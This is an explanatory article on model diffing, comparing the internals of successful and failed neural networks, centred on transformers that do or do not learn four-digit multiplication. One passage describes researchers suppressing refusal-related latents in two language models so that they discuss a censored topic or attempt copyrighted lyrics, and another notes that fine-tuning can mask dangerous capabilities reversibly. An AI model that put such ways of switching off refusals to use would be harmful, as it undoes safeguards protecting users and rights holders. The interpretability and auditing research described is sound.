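# Diagnosing training failures by comparing the internals of successful and failed models

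## What it means to compare a model that learned with one that did not

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, but nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up using. When training goes wrong, the developer has no faulty line of code to find and sees little more than a bad score. One way to diagnose the failure is to compare the network's internals with those of a closely matched network that trained successfully, and look for what the successful one computes that the other doesn't. The tools for this come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's outputs.

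*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) trained such a pair to multiply four-digit numbers. Both networks had the same small design and were trained on the same 80,800 problems. The first network's training examples initially included the intermediate steps of long multiplication, which the researchers removed a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. The second network was trained only on questions and answers throughout. The first solved every test problem, while the second solved about 1% of them. A network with six times as many layers did no better than the second when trained the same way.

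The second network's failure can't be explained by its size, because the first network has the same design and learned to multiply. Training could have produced whatever the second network lacks, but did not. The first network also gives researchers an idea of what to look for, though there may be other ways to multiply. In a pair like this, the network that acquired the behaviour is called the successful model and the other is called the failed model.

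### The parts and the tools

Most of the networks studied in this work are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer adds to this list in two steps. First, several attention heads working in parallel bring in information from other tokens. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much information it takes from each token. Then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's numbers separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the running total as a shared channel that every part reads from and writes to. Because each part's output is added to this total,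 an experimenter can remove or replace what a single head has written and let the rest of the network carry on. Researchers call a group of parts that together produce one behaviour a circuit. "Mechanism" is a looser term that also covers the form in which the network holds information.

Training from scratch begins with random weights. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They also often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

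Researchers use a probe to find out what information an activation contains. A probe is a second, much smaller model that learns to predict some quantity from the first model's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is close to the true quantity on new examples, the activation contains information about that quantity.

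Activation patching is an intervention in which the experimenter copies an activation or an attention pattern from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. The two runs might use a prompt that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. In cross-model patching, the copied part comes from a different model or checkpoint. Steering is cruder and needs no second run. It adds a fixed direction to the model's activations as it runs, commonly the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

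Researchers can also find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few. This helps because single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little from reading them one by one. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and people label it by looking at the texts that activate it. A crosscoder does the same for two models at once, with one shared dictionary.

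### What differs between the two models

The two multiplication networks differ in training method, but other pairs differ only in their random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using the same data and settings, and then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. A pair with one run from each cluster is attractive for diagnosis because the data and settings can't explain the difference.

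The models can instead differ in their training data. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of a text collection and showed that filtering could keep a model from acquiring knowledge related to biological hazards. The starting model can also differ, as when the same further training succeeds from one model and fails from another.

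In the remaining kind of pair, one model is an earlier version of the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model LLaMA-7B with versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic. The fine-tuned versions had also become better at an apparently unrelated task, keeping track of which object is in which box, with 82% accuracy against 66% for the original. Calling 66% a failure would be too strong, but the logic of the comparison is the same.

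An ancestor comparison compares a model with the earlier checkpoint it was trained from, which serves as the reference model. Training changes many things at once. A fine-tuned model may have picked up a tone, a format and a new skill together, and an ancestor comparison will show all of them. A sibling comparison compares two models trained from the same checkpoint. Changes that both models went through largely cancel out, so the remaining differences are more likely to be related to the behaviour that only one of them acquired.

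Barez and colleagues describe a controlled version of the sibling comparison, the forked-run experiment, in which researchers start several runs from one checkpoint, vary a single factor, and compare the results. Their survey recounts work by Frankle and co-workers on runs that differed only in the randomness of training. Runs that split early could settle into quite different solutions, whereas runs that split later tended to end in closely connected ones. A researcher can therefore fork at several checkpoints to find out roughly when the outcome became fixed.

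Two networks that start from different random weights share no checkpoint, and they may represent the same information along different directions. A number copied from one can therefore be meaningless in the other. Drift causes a milder version of this problem between distant checkpoints of a single run. The problem is most severe between models with different architectures, where researchers need a crosscoder or a similar tool to translate between the models before they can compare anything. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this case because new language models often have new architectures.

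### Where the idea came from

This kind of comparison is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. The idea goes back to Chris Olah and the Clarity team that Olah led at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (November 2019) described it as a way to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts. An overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training. Olah commented that the post was a fairly accurate account.

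Anthropic's interpretability team spelled out the comparison with code review, which that post does not make, in a 2024 note on crosscoders published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Engineers review software by looking at what has changed since the last version, and the note suggests that auditors might review a model's safety by looking at how it differs from one already in use. The note dates the Clarity team's first statement of the problem to 2018. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) illustrates how much less there is to review with the example of an update that changes 50 lines of a million-line program.

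Many researchers now use the term more narrowly, for the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. The practical reason, according to Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, is that the effects of fine-tuning ought to be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training and aims at narrower changes. An auditor uses these tools to find a change that nobody asked for, while someone diagnosing a failed run uses them to find which intended change didn't happen.

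### Three ways for a mechanism to be missing

A failed model may lack the mechanism entirely. If so, a probe should do badly on the intermediate quantities that the task requires, and patching in a single part from the successful model should achieve little, because the later parts never learned to use its output. More of the same training should not help much either. The multiplication pair looks like this case. The failed network's scores levelled off after 13 passes through the data and had not changed after 60, and probes recovered the sums that each digit of the answer depends on much less accurately than in the successful network.

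The failed model may instead have the mechanism, but in a form that is too weak or that the rest of the network doesn't use. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the mechanism in LLaMA-7B was weak, because mostly the same attention heads tracked the boxes before and after fine-tuning, and did it better afterwards. If the mechanism is weak, a probe should succeed on the failed model, perhaps with more error, and patching in a stronger version of one step from the successful model should raise the score considerably. If the mechanism is present but unused, the probe succeeds, but erasing the information doesn't change the output. Barez and colleagues point out that this second result needs careful interpretation, because a network may hold the same information in several places and use another copy when one is erased.

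The last possibility is suppression, where the mechanism works but something else in the model blocks it. The search is then for something extra in the failed model, and removing it should restore the behaviour without using anything from the successful model. Anthropic reports an example from Qwen3-8B, a Chinese language model that ordinarily refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The researchers found a latent that was active on rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they turned it down, the model discussed the massacre, showing that it already had the knowledge.

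A single behaviour can need more than one diagnosis. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the same project found a latent tied to refusing requests for copyrighted text. Turning that latent down made the model try to write out song lyrics, but it began making them up after a short snippet. The refusal had been blocking the attempt, and the model apparently had not memorised the lyrics accurately, although the intervention may also have damaged its recall.

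Scores alone cannot separate these cases, since a model that lacks a skill and a model that has it but suppresses it can both score zero. The difference matters a lot when the skill is dangerous. The 2024 note from Anthropic's team cites evidence that fine-tuning can mask a capability in a way that is easy to reverse. A developer who assumed such a model was incapable would underestimate what a user with a little computing power could get out of it.

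### Three tests, from weaker to stronger

A difference that a probe can read is the weakest evidence for a diagnosis. Barez and colleagues warn that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. They also warn that a complicated enough probe can produce the right answer from noise. A matched pair gives some protection, since the researcher can train the same simple probe on both models and look at the gap between them. But even a large gap shows only what information is present, and the network might never use it.

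Copying an internal difference from one model into the other tests whether it affects behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the direction of copying matters for patches between two runs of a single model. Copying an activation from a good run into a bad one shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from bad to good shows whether the behaviour depends on it. A part that rescues the failed model may still be unnecessary in the successful model if that model has a backup. Prakash and colleagues patched parts of the box-tracking circuit from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B and improved its performance, which also showed that the models' internal codes were still similar enough for the patch to work.

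A convenient measure of such a result is the recovery fraction, the share of the gap between the two models that the patch closes:

recovery fraction = (patched score − failed score) / (successful score − failed score)

Suppose the failed model answers 20% of questions correctly and the successful model 80%. The researcher copies one attention head's output from the successful model into the failed one, and the score rises to 50%. The recovery fraction is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5. If patching in a different head alone raises the score to 68%, its fraction is 0.8. The two fractions add up to 1.3 because the heads overlap in what they do, so the fractions can't be read as shares of one total. A patch that lowered the score to 14% would have a fraction of −0.1. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a nearly identical score for patches within one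 model, with 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the intact run, and also notes that values can fall outside that range.

The fraction depends on which score is used to calculate it. The failed multiplication network got about 1% of whole answers right but about 81% of individual digits. A patch that repaired one of the digits it tends to miss would raise the digit score but could leave the whole-answer score unchanged, so the same experiment might seem to have partly worked or to have had no effect. In language models, the usual choice is between the probability of the right answer and the difference in logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that this choice changes which token positions seem to matter. The fraction is also unreliable when the gap between the models is small.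 If they score 50% and 52%, one percentage point of noise is half the gap.

The most demanding test is to train the supposed missing piece into the failed model and see whether it then learns. Bai and colleagues ran this test directly after reading the difference, without patching between the two networks. They removed the worked steps and gave the small network an extra training target, the running sum that the probes had failed to find. It reached 99% accuracy. This strongly supports the diagnosis, because it predicted which change to training would work. Some doubt remains, since an extra target can help a network for more than one reason, and showing that a difference between two models caused the failure takes further argument. The repaired network's attention patterns were also similar, but not identical, to those of the network that learned from worked steps. One of its heads attended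 to all the necessary digits at once, which Bai and colleagues had not seen in the other network.

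## Multiplication: one transformer learns it, another does not

Multiplication suits this kind of comparison because anyone can calculate the intermediate numbers that a correct method produces. Researchers can then look for one of those numbers in both the successful network and the failed one. Bai and colleagues did this with their two small transformers, which had to answer four-digit problems without writing out any working. The failure depends on that restriction. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model from 2019, to write out its working, and it multiplied even nine-digit numbers with an accuracy that rounds to 100%.

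### The running value

On paper, most people multiply by rows, one for each digit of the second number, and then add up the rows. The same calculation also works by columns. Number the digits of the two factors from the units upwards, as a₀, a₁, a₂ and b₀, b₁, b₂. Each product of two single digits, aᵢ × bⱼ, is a partial product, and it belongs to column i + j of the answer. The total for column k is the sum of its partial products plus the carry from the column before:

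vₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

This total is the running value, which Bai and colleagues call the running sum. Its last digit is the answer digit cₖ, and whatever stands in front of the last digit is the carry rₖ into the next column:

cₖ = vₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊vₖ / 10⌋

Nothing carries into the units column, so r₋₁ is 0. For 12 × 34 the calculation goes like this:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running value | Answer digit | Carry out |
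|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The running values are 8, 10 and 4, and the answer is 408.

Multiplying four-digit numbers requires keeping track of many more intermediate results. For 8331 × 5015, the running values are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4, and their last digits, read backwards, give the answer, 41,779,965. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on ten partial products, and the millions digit depends on all sixteen.

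A person multiplying by hand passes the carry from one column to the next. A two-layer transformer has trouble doing this because its second layer can read only what the first layer produced at earlier positions. If the second layer completes a running value while writing one digit, it can't look that value up while writing the next. The network has to assemble each running value again from digits that may be far apart in the text, except for what it can work out from the answer digits already written. Researchers call this reliance on distant digits a long-range dependency.

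### Training with steps that disappear

The successful network learned through implicit chain-of-thought training. A chain of thought is a series of written intermediate steps, and the method aims to have the network do those steps in its activations instead of writing them out. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a version in which one network writes out its steps and another learns to predict the first one's activations. Deng and colleagues replaced this with a simpler method, in which they train a network to write the steps, then delete the steps from the training examples a few at a time.

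Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with 12 × 34. The network writes every number backwards, units first, because carries run in that direction. It first learns to produce "8 4 + 0 6 3", which is 48 + 360 reversed, followed by the answer "8 0 4". The next stage removes the leading 8 from the training examples, the one after that removes the 4, and after six deletions the network has to go directly from question to answer. Each deletion disturbs training, so they reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and occasionally delete extra symbols early to make the next stage less abrupt. GPT-2 Small trained in this way solved all the four-digit problems in their test and 99% of the nine-digit ones. The same model trained on answers alone solved 29% and 0%.

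Bai and colleagues kept the method but shrank the network to two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest design they found in which the method works and ordinary training fails. They started from random weights so that GPT-2's earlier training could not affect the result. They deleted eight symbols of working per pass through the data, and after 13 passes the network solved every test problem.

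The steps in the successful network's training examples followed the row method. For 8331 × 5015, they included the rows 41,655 and 83,310 and their subtotal, 124,965. None of these is a running value, so if a probe finds running values in the network, it is finding more than a copy of the steps the network once learned to write.

The other network also wrote its answers starting with the units digit. It did as badly on its training problems as on new ones, so it never fitted its training data. If it had memorised the training set without learning to generalise, it would have scored high on the training problems and low on new ones.

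Its scores of 81% on individual digits and 1% on whole answers are compatible, because errors at just a couple of positions can make nearly every answer wrong. For example, a network that always gets six of the eight digits right and guesses the other two at random will get 77.5% of digits right but only 1% of whole answers.

### What one network has and the other lacks

Bai and colleagues first replaced one digit of the question at a time with a random one and measured how the logits for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, each answer digit responded to the question digits it depends on. In the failed network, some of these links were missing for the middle answer digits. The result for the successful network was almost guaranteed, since a network that gets every answer right must respond to every digit that matters. The test is more useful on the failed network, where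 it shows which dependencies the network did not learn.

A linear probe recovered the running value much better from the successful network than from the failed one. This gap is stronger evidence, because a network could in principle get the right digit without representing the running value. To write a 9, it needs only the total's last digit, and whether the total is 19 or 49 makes no difference until the next column.

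The attention patterns suggest how the successful network builds the running value. In the first layer, heads at positions throughout the text attend to one digit from each factor and store information about that pair at their own position. In the second layer, heads at an answer position attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. The hundreds digit needs six pairs, including those that affect it only through the carry. Bai and colleagues describe this process as caching and retrieving partial products. The attention connections form a tree, with the answer digit at the root and the digits of the question as the leaves, and the failed network has no such tree.

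A head's attention pattern shows where it gets information, but the network may not need that information. The usual way to check is to disable the head. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, using a one-layer network that multiplies long numbers by a single digit. They replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. On basic digit products, disabling one head raised the loss from zero to 5.55, while disabling either of the others raised it to no more than 0.63. So heads in a small multiplying network can have separate functions that the network depends on, although this task is much easier than the one Bai and colleagues studied.

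The remaining difference is geometric. When a head divides its attention between two digits, its output is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for those digits. Each digit has ten possible vectors, so there are a hundred possible sums. These form a Minkowski sum, with a small copy of one digit's set of points around each point of the other's. The head has only added the vectors, but if the hundred points are distinct, each identifies a pair of digits, and later parts of the network can compute the pair's product.

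The digits are represented by a few wave-shaped functions, known as a Fourier basis. One pair of waves repeats every five digits, which places 0 and 5 at the same corner of a pentagon, 1 and 6 at the next corner, and so on. Another component separates even digits from odd ones, which splits each pair and forms two parallel pentagons, or a pentagonal prism.

With six waves, Bai and colleagues account for a median of 84% of the variation in the network's input vectors for the ten digits, 95% in the output weights of its last MLP and 99% in its final activations. Six waves would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the figure for the final activations is impressive and the one for the input vectors less so. Bai and colleagues also report perfect fits with a larger set of ten waves, but any ten independent functions can fit ten points perfectly.

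The failed network reportedly lacks this geometry. Still, this finding has the weakest connection to the failure, because an orderly arrangement of digits could just as well be a by-product of successful training.

### Training stalls on the middle digits

Bai and colleagues then tracked the failed network's training loss for each answer digit separately. The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, but the loss for the middle digits levelled off well above zero. The 12-layer network's loss curves looked much the same.

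The units and leading digits of a product are easier to get right, for different reasons. The units digit depends on a single partial product. The leading digit can depend on all of them, but the first digits of the two factors usually determine it. The middle digits have neither advantage. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work on disabled heads, a one-layer transformer multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers. It got the units digit right every time and the leading digit 91% of the time. Its accuracy on the digits from the hundreds to the ten-millions was between 9% and 14%, and guessing would give 10%.

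Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training leaves the network in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss although a much better solution exists elsewhere. We know the better solution exists because the successful network has the same design. It is harder to tell whether the failed network is in a true local optimum. Its scores had stopped improving, but that would also happen on a very long plateau.

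### Supplying the missing number

To train the running value into the failing design, Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer. At each answer position the readout had to predict the running value, and its squared error counted towards the loss:

L_extra = average over 2 heads and 8 answer digits of (predicted vₖ − true vₖ)²

L_total = L_answer + λ × L_extra

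Here L_answer is the ordinary loss for predicting the next symbol, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The readouts affect the network only through training, by pushing the two heads to carry information from which a simple formula can recover the running value. They are not used to produce the answer. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99%. It again learned the outermost digits first, but this time it went on to learn the inner ones, ending with the hundred-thousands digit.

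The repair is strong evidence for the diagnosis, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it might seem to. The two original networks differed in supervision as well as in outcome, so some of what the successful network learned from being taught with steps may have nothing to do with why the other one failed. The repair does not resolve this, because the repaired network also received information about intermediate results that the failed network never had.

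The extra loss may also help for a reason other than distance. The ordinary loss treats each digit as a separate category. If the true running value is 49, an internal estimate of 48 gives the wrong digit, while an estimate of 39 gives the right one despite being much further off. Squared error on the running value falls as the estimate gets closer, so the network can learn a rough estimate first and then improve it. If this is right, the failed network does lack the running value, as Bai and colleagues say, but it never learned one because rough estimates do so little to reduce the ordinary loss. One could test this by adding an extra loss that falls just as smoothly with partial progress but targets a different quantity.

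Bai and colleagues did not copy anything from one network into the other, so there is no recovery fraction for the running value, meaning no estimate of how much of the gap it would close with the other weights held fixed. The repaired network has an extra head that attends to all the relevant digits at once, which suggests that more than one arrangement of heads can compute the running value.

### Spaces between the digits

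*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) provides some of the missing causal evidence, using a different set of networks. These were six-layer transformers trained on a million four-digit problems paired only with their answers. The network trained on digits with no spaces between them solved 1% of problems. With a space between adjacent digits, three runs solved 89%, 80% and 78%. The networks with spaces learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, while the network without spaces never learned the middle ones.

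A difference in supervision complicates the comparison by Bai and colleagues, but this pair has no such difference. Although the spaces give the network no information about carries, Satariyan and colleagues suggest that they give it a place to compute the next digit. A transformer predicts each symbol from the position just before it, and without spaces that position already has to represent a digit. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that extra positions allow, and they trained the version without spaces only once.

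The researchers then patched activations within the best of the successful networks. Two problems can have the same sum of partial products in some column, say 23, but different incoming carries. In the first, a carry of 10 makes the total 33 and the digit 3; in the second, a carry of 5 makes the total 28 and the digit 8. The researchers copied the activation at the space before that digit from the second problem into the first. If the activation holds the carry, the network should now write 8 instead of 3.

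For the thousands digit, the patch caused the switch in 84% of cases when applied after the fifth of the six layers. Patches at other positions at that stage did almost nothing. But the carry for the ten-thousands digit first appeared at a neighbouring position, and patching the digit's own position after the fifth layer worked only 15% of the time.

The two problems in each pair share the same column sum, so the experiment can't tell whether the space holds the carry alone or the carry already added to that sum. Satariyan and colleagues note this limitation. It hardly matters for the diagnosis by Bai and colleagues, because the carry added to the column sum is the running value. Either way, a network trained only on answers learned to represent and use one of these quantities. Distance alone also doesn't easily explain why the network learned better with spaces between the digits, since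 the spaces put the digits further apart.

### A better training recipe for answers alone

The 2024 paper by Qiu and colleagues reports that a transformer can learn to multiply five-digit numbers from answers alone. The result holds up, with some qualifications. Their one-layer network solved 0% of problems. They tried adding layers, writing the answer in reverse, units first, and mixing in easy problems where the second number has only one digit that can be nonzero. Adding layers alone raised the score to 1.6%. Adding layers and reversing the answers gave 8.7%, adding layers and easy problems gave 64.9%, and all three changes together gave 99.9%.

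Depth matters a good deal in this recipe. With reversed answers, two layers reached 33.6%, four layers 97.4% and twelve layers 99.9%.

The 2026 version attributes the 99.9% to depth and reversal and does not list easy problems as an ingredient, which conflicts with the earlier 8.7%. The most likely explanation is that the easy problems were still in the training data, because the 2026 score for depth alone, 79.1%, is identical to the 2024 score for a twelve-layer network with answers in the normal order. The 2024 scores by depth seem to include the easy problems, since the eight-layer figure, 64.9%, matches the score for depth and easy problems combined. The stated length of training is also puzzling, because it comes to 128,000 problems in the earlier version and 320,000 in the later one, whereas Satariyan and colleagues trained their networks on 12.8 million, counting repeats.

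These results conflict less than they seem to. The 12-layer network that failed for Bai and colleagues already wrote its answers units first, so it had two of the three ingredients, and Qiu and colleagues got only 8.7% with those two. The third ingredient, easy problems, makes the difference, perhaps because a network can then learn single products and carries before it has to add up several overlapping rows. Qiu and colleagues studied attention maps but trained no probes for the running value, so it is unknown whether their network solves the problem the way Bai and colleagues describe.

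The amount of data probably matters as well. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, like the larger network that failed, but it got 29% of four-digit problems right when Deng and colleagues trained it on answers alone. It had already been trained on ordinary text, and they used 808,000 problems, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues. Deng and colleagues also list scores between 80% and 95% without written steps for three models called MathGLM, which another group built for arithmetic. But Qiu and colleagues describe MathGLM's training as step by step, so those scores may not show what training on answers alone can achieve.

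Bai and colleagues tested two model sizes on one training set, which is too little to support a UChicago Data Science Institute news article's description of the failed model as trapped "no matter how long it trains, or how large it scales." The article also attributes the failure to an architecture that can't store and retrieve intermediate results. The successful network does both with the same architecture, so the failure came from the training recipe.

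The article opens by stating that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. Deng and colleagues found a similar failure in GPT-4, a model from 2023, which solved 4% of such problems when it had to answer at once and 77% when it could write out its steps. A system from 2026 can write out long working or run a calculator, so experiments on small transformers that aren't allowed to do either have no bearing on how well it multiplies.

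### Is the long-range dependency real?

Bai and colleagues present the failure as a difficulty with long-range dependencies. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a single line of symbols and giving it to a network with a fixed number of layers, not from multiplication itself. Long multiplication on paper needs only neighbouring digits and a carry at each step. Wei calls such a property a mirage if changing the encoding and architecture removes it and also leads to a simpler rule that works on a wider range of problems.

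To show that this is possible, Wei lays out two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. A neural cellular automaton then updates the grid repeatedly. This small network applies the same rule to every cell, using only the cell itself and its immediate neighbours. Values move diagonally towards the first column, and carries pass down that column one cell at a time. The network has 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits, and in tests it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error, taking about one step per bit.

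Two features of the set-up make the task easier than the one Bai and colleagues posed. The grid contains every partial product from the start, so the network only has to learn to add them up and carry. Wei also trained the network on correct intermediate states, using a program that ran the true rule for a random number of steps and having the network predict the next grid. The failed transformer received no such help, so the automaton is closer to the repaired transformer in how much help it had.

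Wei gave the same grids and training to five other networks, including three transformers. All learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to apply the rule repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. This suggests that, even with a grid and correct steps, a network also needs an architecture that can repeat a local rule reliably. However, Wei tested whether networks could handle longer numbers, while Bai and colleagues kept the length fixed at four digits.

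The objection refutes the claim that multiplication itself requires a network to connect distant symbols. Wei has demonstrated local multiplication only in binary, but expects decimal carries to remain local with a more elaborate encoding. The comparison between the two transformers still holds, because both had two layers and received the problem as a line of symbols. Both therefore had to connect distant symbols, and only one learned to do so. Even in the automaton, information from the carries has to reach the digits it affects, but it travels there through thousands of small steps, which a two-layer transformer doesn't have.

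Wei also trained smaller versions of the automaton, each from ten seeds. All ten runs learned the rule with 321 parameters, nine did with 161, and only three did with 81. Five of the seven failures at 81 parameters put the carries in the wrong place, although they differed from the three successful runs only in their seed.

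## Same training recipe, different random seed

The cleanest comparison for diagnosing a failed model is with a successful one that differs only in its random seed, as in Wei's experiment with automata. Because an identical set-up succeeded, the failed run must have had enough parameters, enough data and a workable training method.

It isn't clear in general whether the starting weights or the order of the training examples matters more. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of how small networks learn to copy from earlier text, reports little or no difference between runs that varied only the order. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Dodge and co-workers in which the weights and the order contributed equally. A researcher who knows which seed failed still doesn't know what the network lacks.

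### Two clusters of outcomes

Comparing two seeds is useful only if their results differ by more than ordinary noise. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on addition, enough to see the whole spread of outcomes. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and the share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. In a second task, counting from one number to another, the largest networks never failed. So researchers can find pairs of successful and failed seeds only in a middle range of sizes, where networks learn the skill in some runs but not all.

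Training a language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-option exam. With 5% exam questions in the mix, most of the 80 runs had near-zero accuracy. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more, and with over 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. Since guessing gives 25%, the clusters differ mainly in whether a run learned to answer with a valid letter. Comparing a failed run with a successful one would therefore explain how a model picks up the answer format, but not much about how it recalls facts.

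A model from a failed seed may also have learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results only on the test sentences. For example, the second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most runs with six-layer networks scored 100% on such sentences, and some scored 0%.

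All-or-nothing scoring can create clusters out of smooth variation. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time will get a 40-digit answer right about 67% of the time, while one with 95% per digit will manage only 13%. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also measured addition with a score that has no threshold:

error = average over test problems of (the largest loss on any one symbol of the answer)

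The researchers used the largest loss on any of the 40 digits because an average would hide a single bad one. The two clusters remained. They also used loss for the exam questions and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results lies from the closest distribution with a single peak. The test rejected a single peak at the 10% mix (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of 80 runs, however, formed one smooth peak. This suggests that the failed runs are normal language models that lack one specific skill, which would help diagnosis.

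### Runs that fail altogether

Other seeds fail more broadly. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine models about the size of GPT-2 Small, of which five were usable. Oskin attributes the high failure rate to the lack of the stabilising techniques that developers normally add. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs, three of which failed. The failed runs had perplexities, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, against 19.0 to 19.7 for the rest. Comparing a healthy model with a broken one will turn up many differences, few of which will bear on any particular skill. *Through the Looking Glass* also warns that broken models can be deceptively easy to interpret, so tidy internals don't prove that a model is healthy.

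Seeds can also matter in large models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. The third did worse at logic and at following instructions, but still reasoned in Greek. Three runs are too few to tell whether the third belongs to a separate cluster or to the low end of a single one.

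### Finding the moment of acquisition

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of language models at the point where a skill appears. They used Pythia, a family of open models released with their training checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs with different seeds, and each run had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

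Their main task was repetition. The prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model must supply that token. A run has the skill if the final checkpoint ranks the correct token as most probable. To find when a run acquired the skill, the researchers tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, then searched the earlier half if the answer was right and the later half if it was wrong. Repeating this halving takes about eight tests instead of 154.

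The search works only if a model keeps a skill once it has learned it. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks, but *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost a closely related copying ability late in training.

All ten runs learned the repetition task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Successful runs learned it at quite different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

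### Previous-token heads and copying heads

A model can repeat a string using two kinds of attention head. For example, the correct continuation of the prompt "5 2 9 5 2" is 9. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of the 9 attends to the token just before it and records in the 9's activation that this token was a 2. In a later layer, a copying head at the final 2 attends to the position whose activation contains that record and copies its token, 9, as the prediction for the next token.

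Olsson and co-workers call this kind of copying head an induction head. It completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. The two heads must be in different layers because the induction head reads the previous-token head's output, so a single-layer network can't do induction this way.

Baherwani and colleagues found both patterns in the repetition task. Just before the jump in probability, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. At the next checkpoint, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy.

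### Patching one checkpoint into the one before

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied them backwards in time. A head's output is the product of its attention pattern S and its values V, the information available at each position. The experimenters ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded its pattern S′. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint with one change:

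normal output of the head = S × V

patched output of the head = S′ × V

The rest of the earlier model ran as usual, and they measured how much the probability of the right token changed. They did this one head at a time and ranked the heads by the size of the change.

Before ranking the heads, they discarded those whose attention to the first token had grown at every position. Models often direct excess attention to that token, and such heads are hard to interpret. The researchers then patched the top 16 remaining heads all at once, which recovered most of the performance the model was about to gain on its own. Patching fewer heads recovered less, so the skill depends on several heads together.

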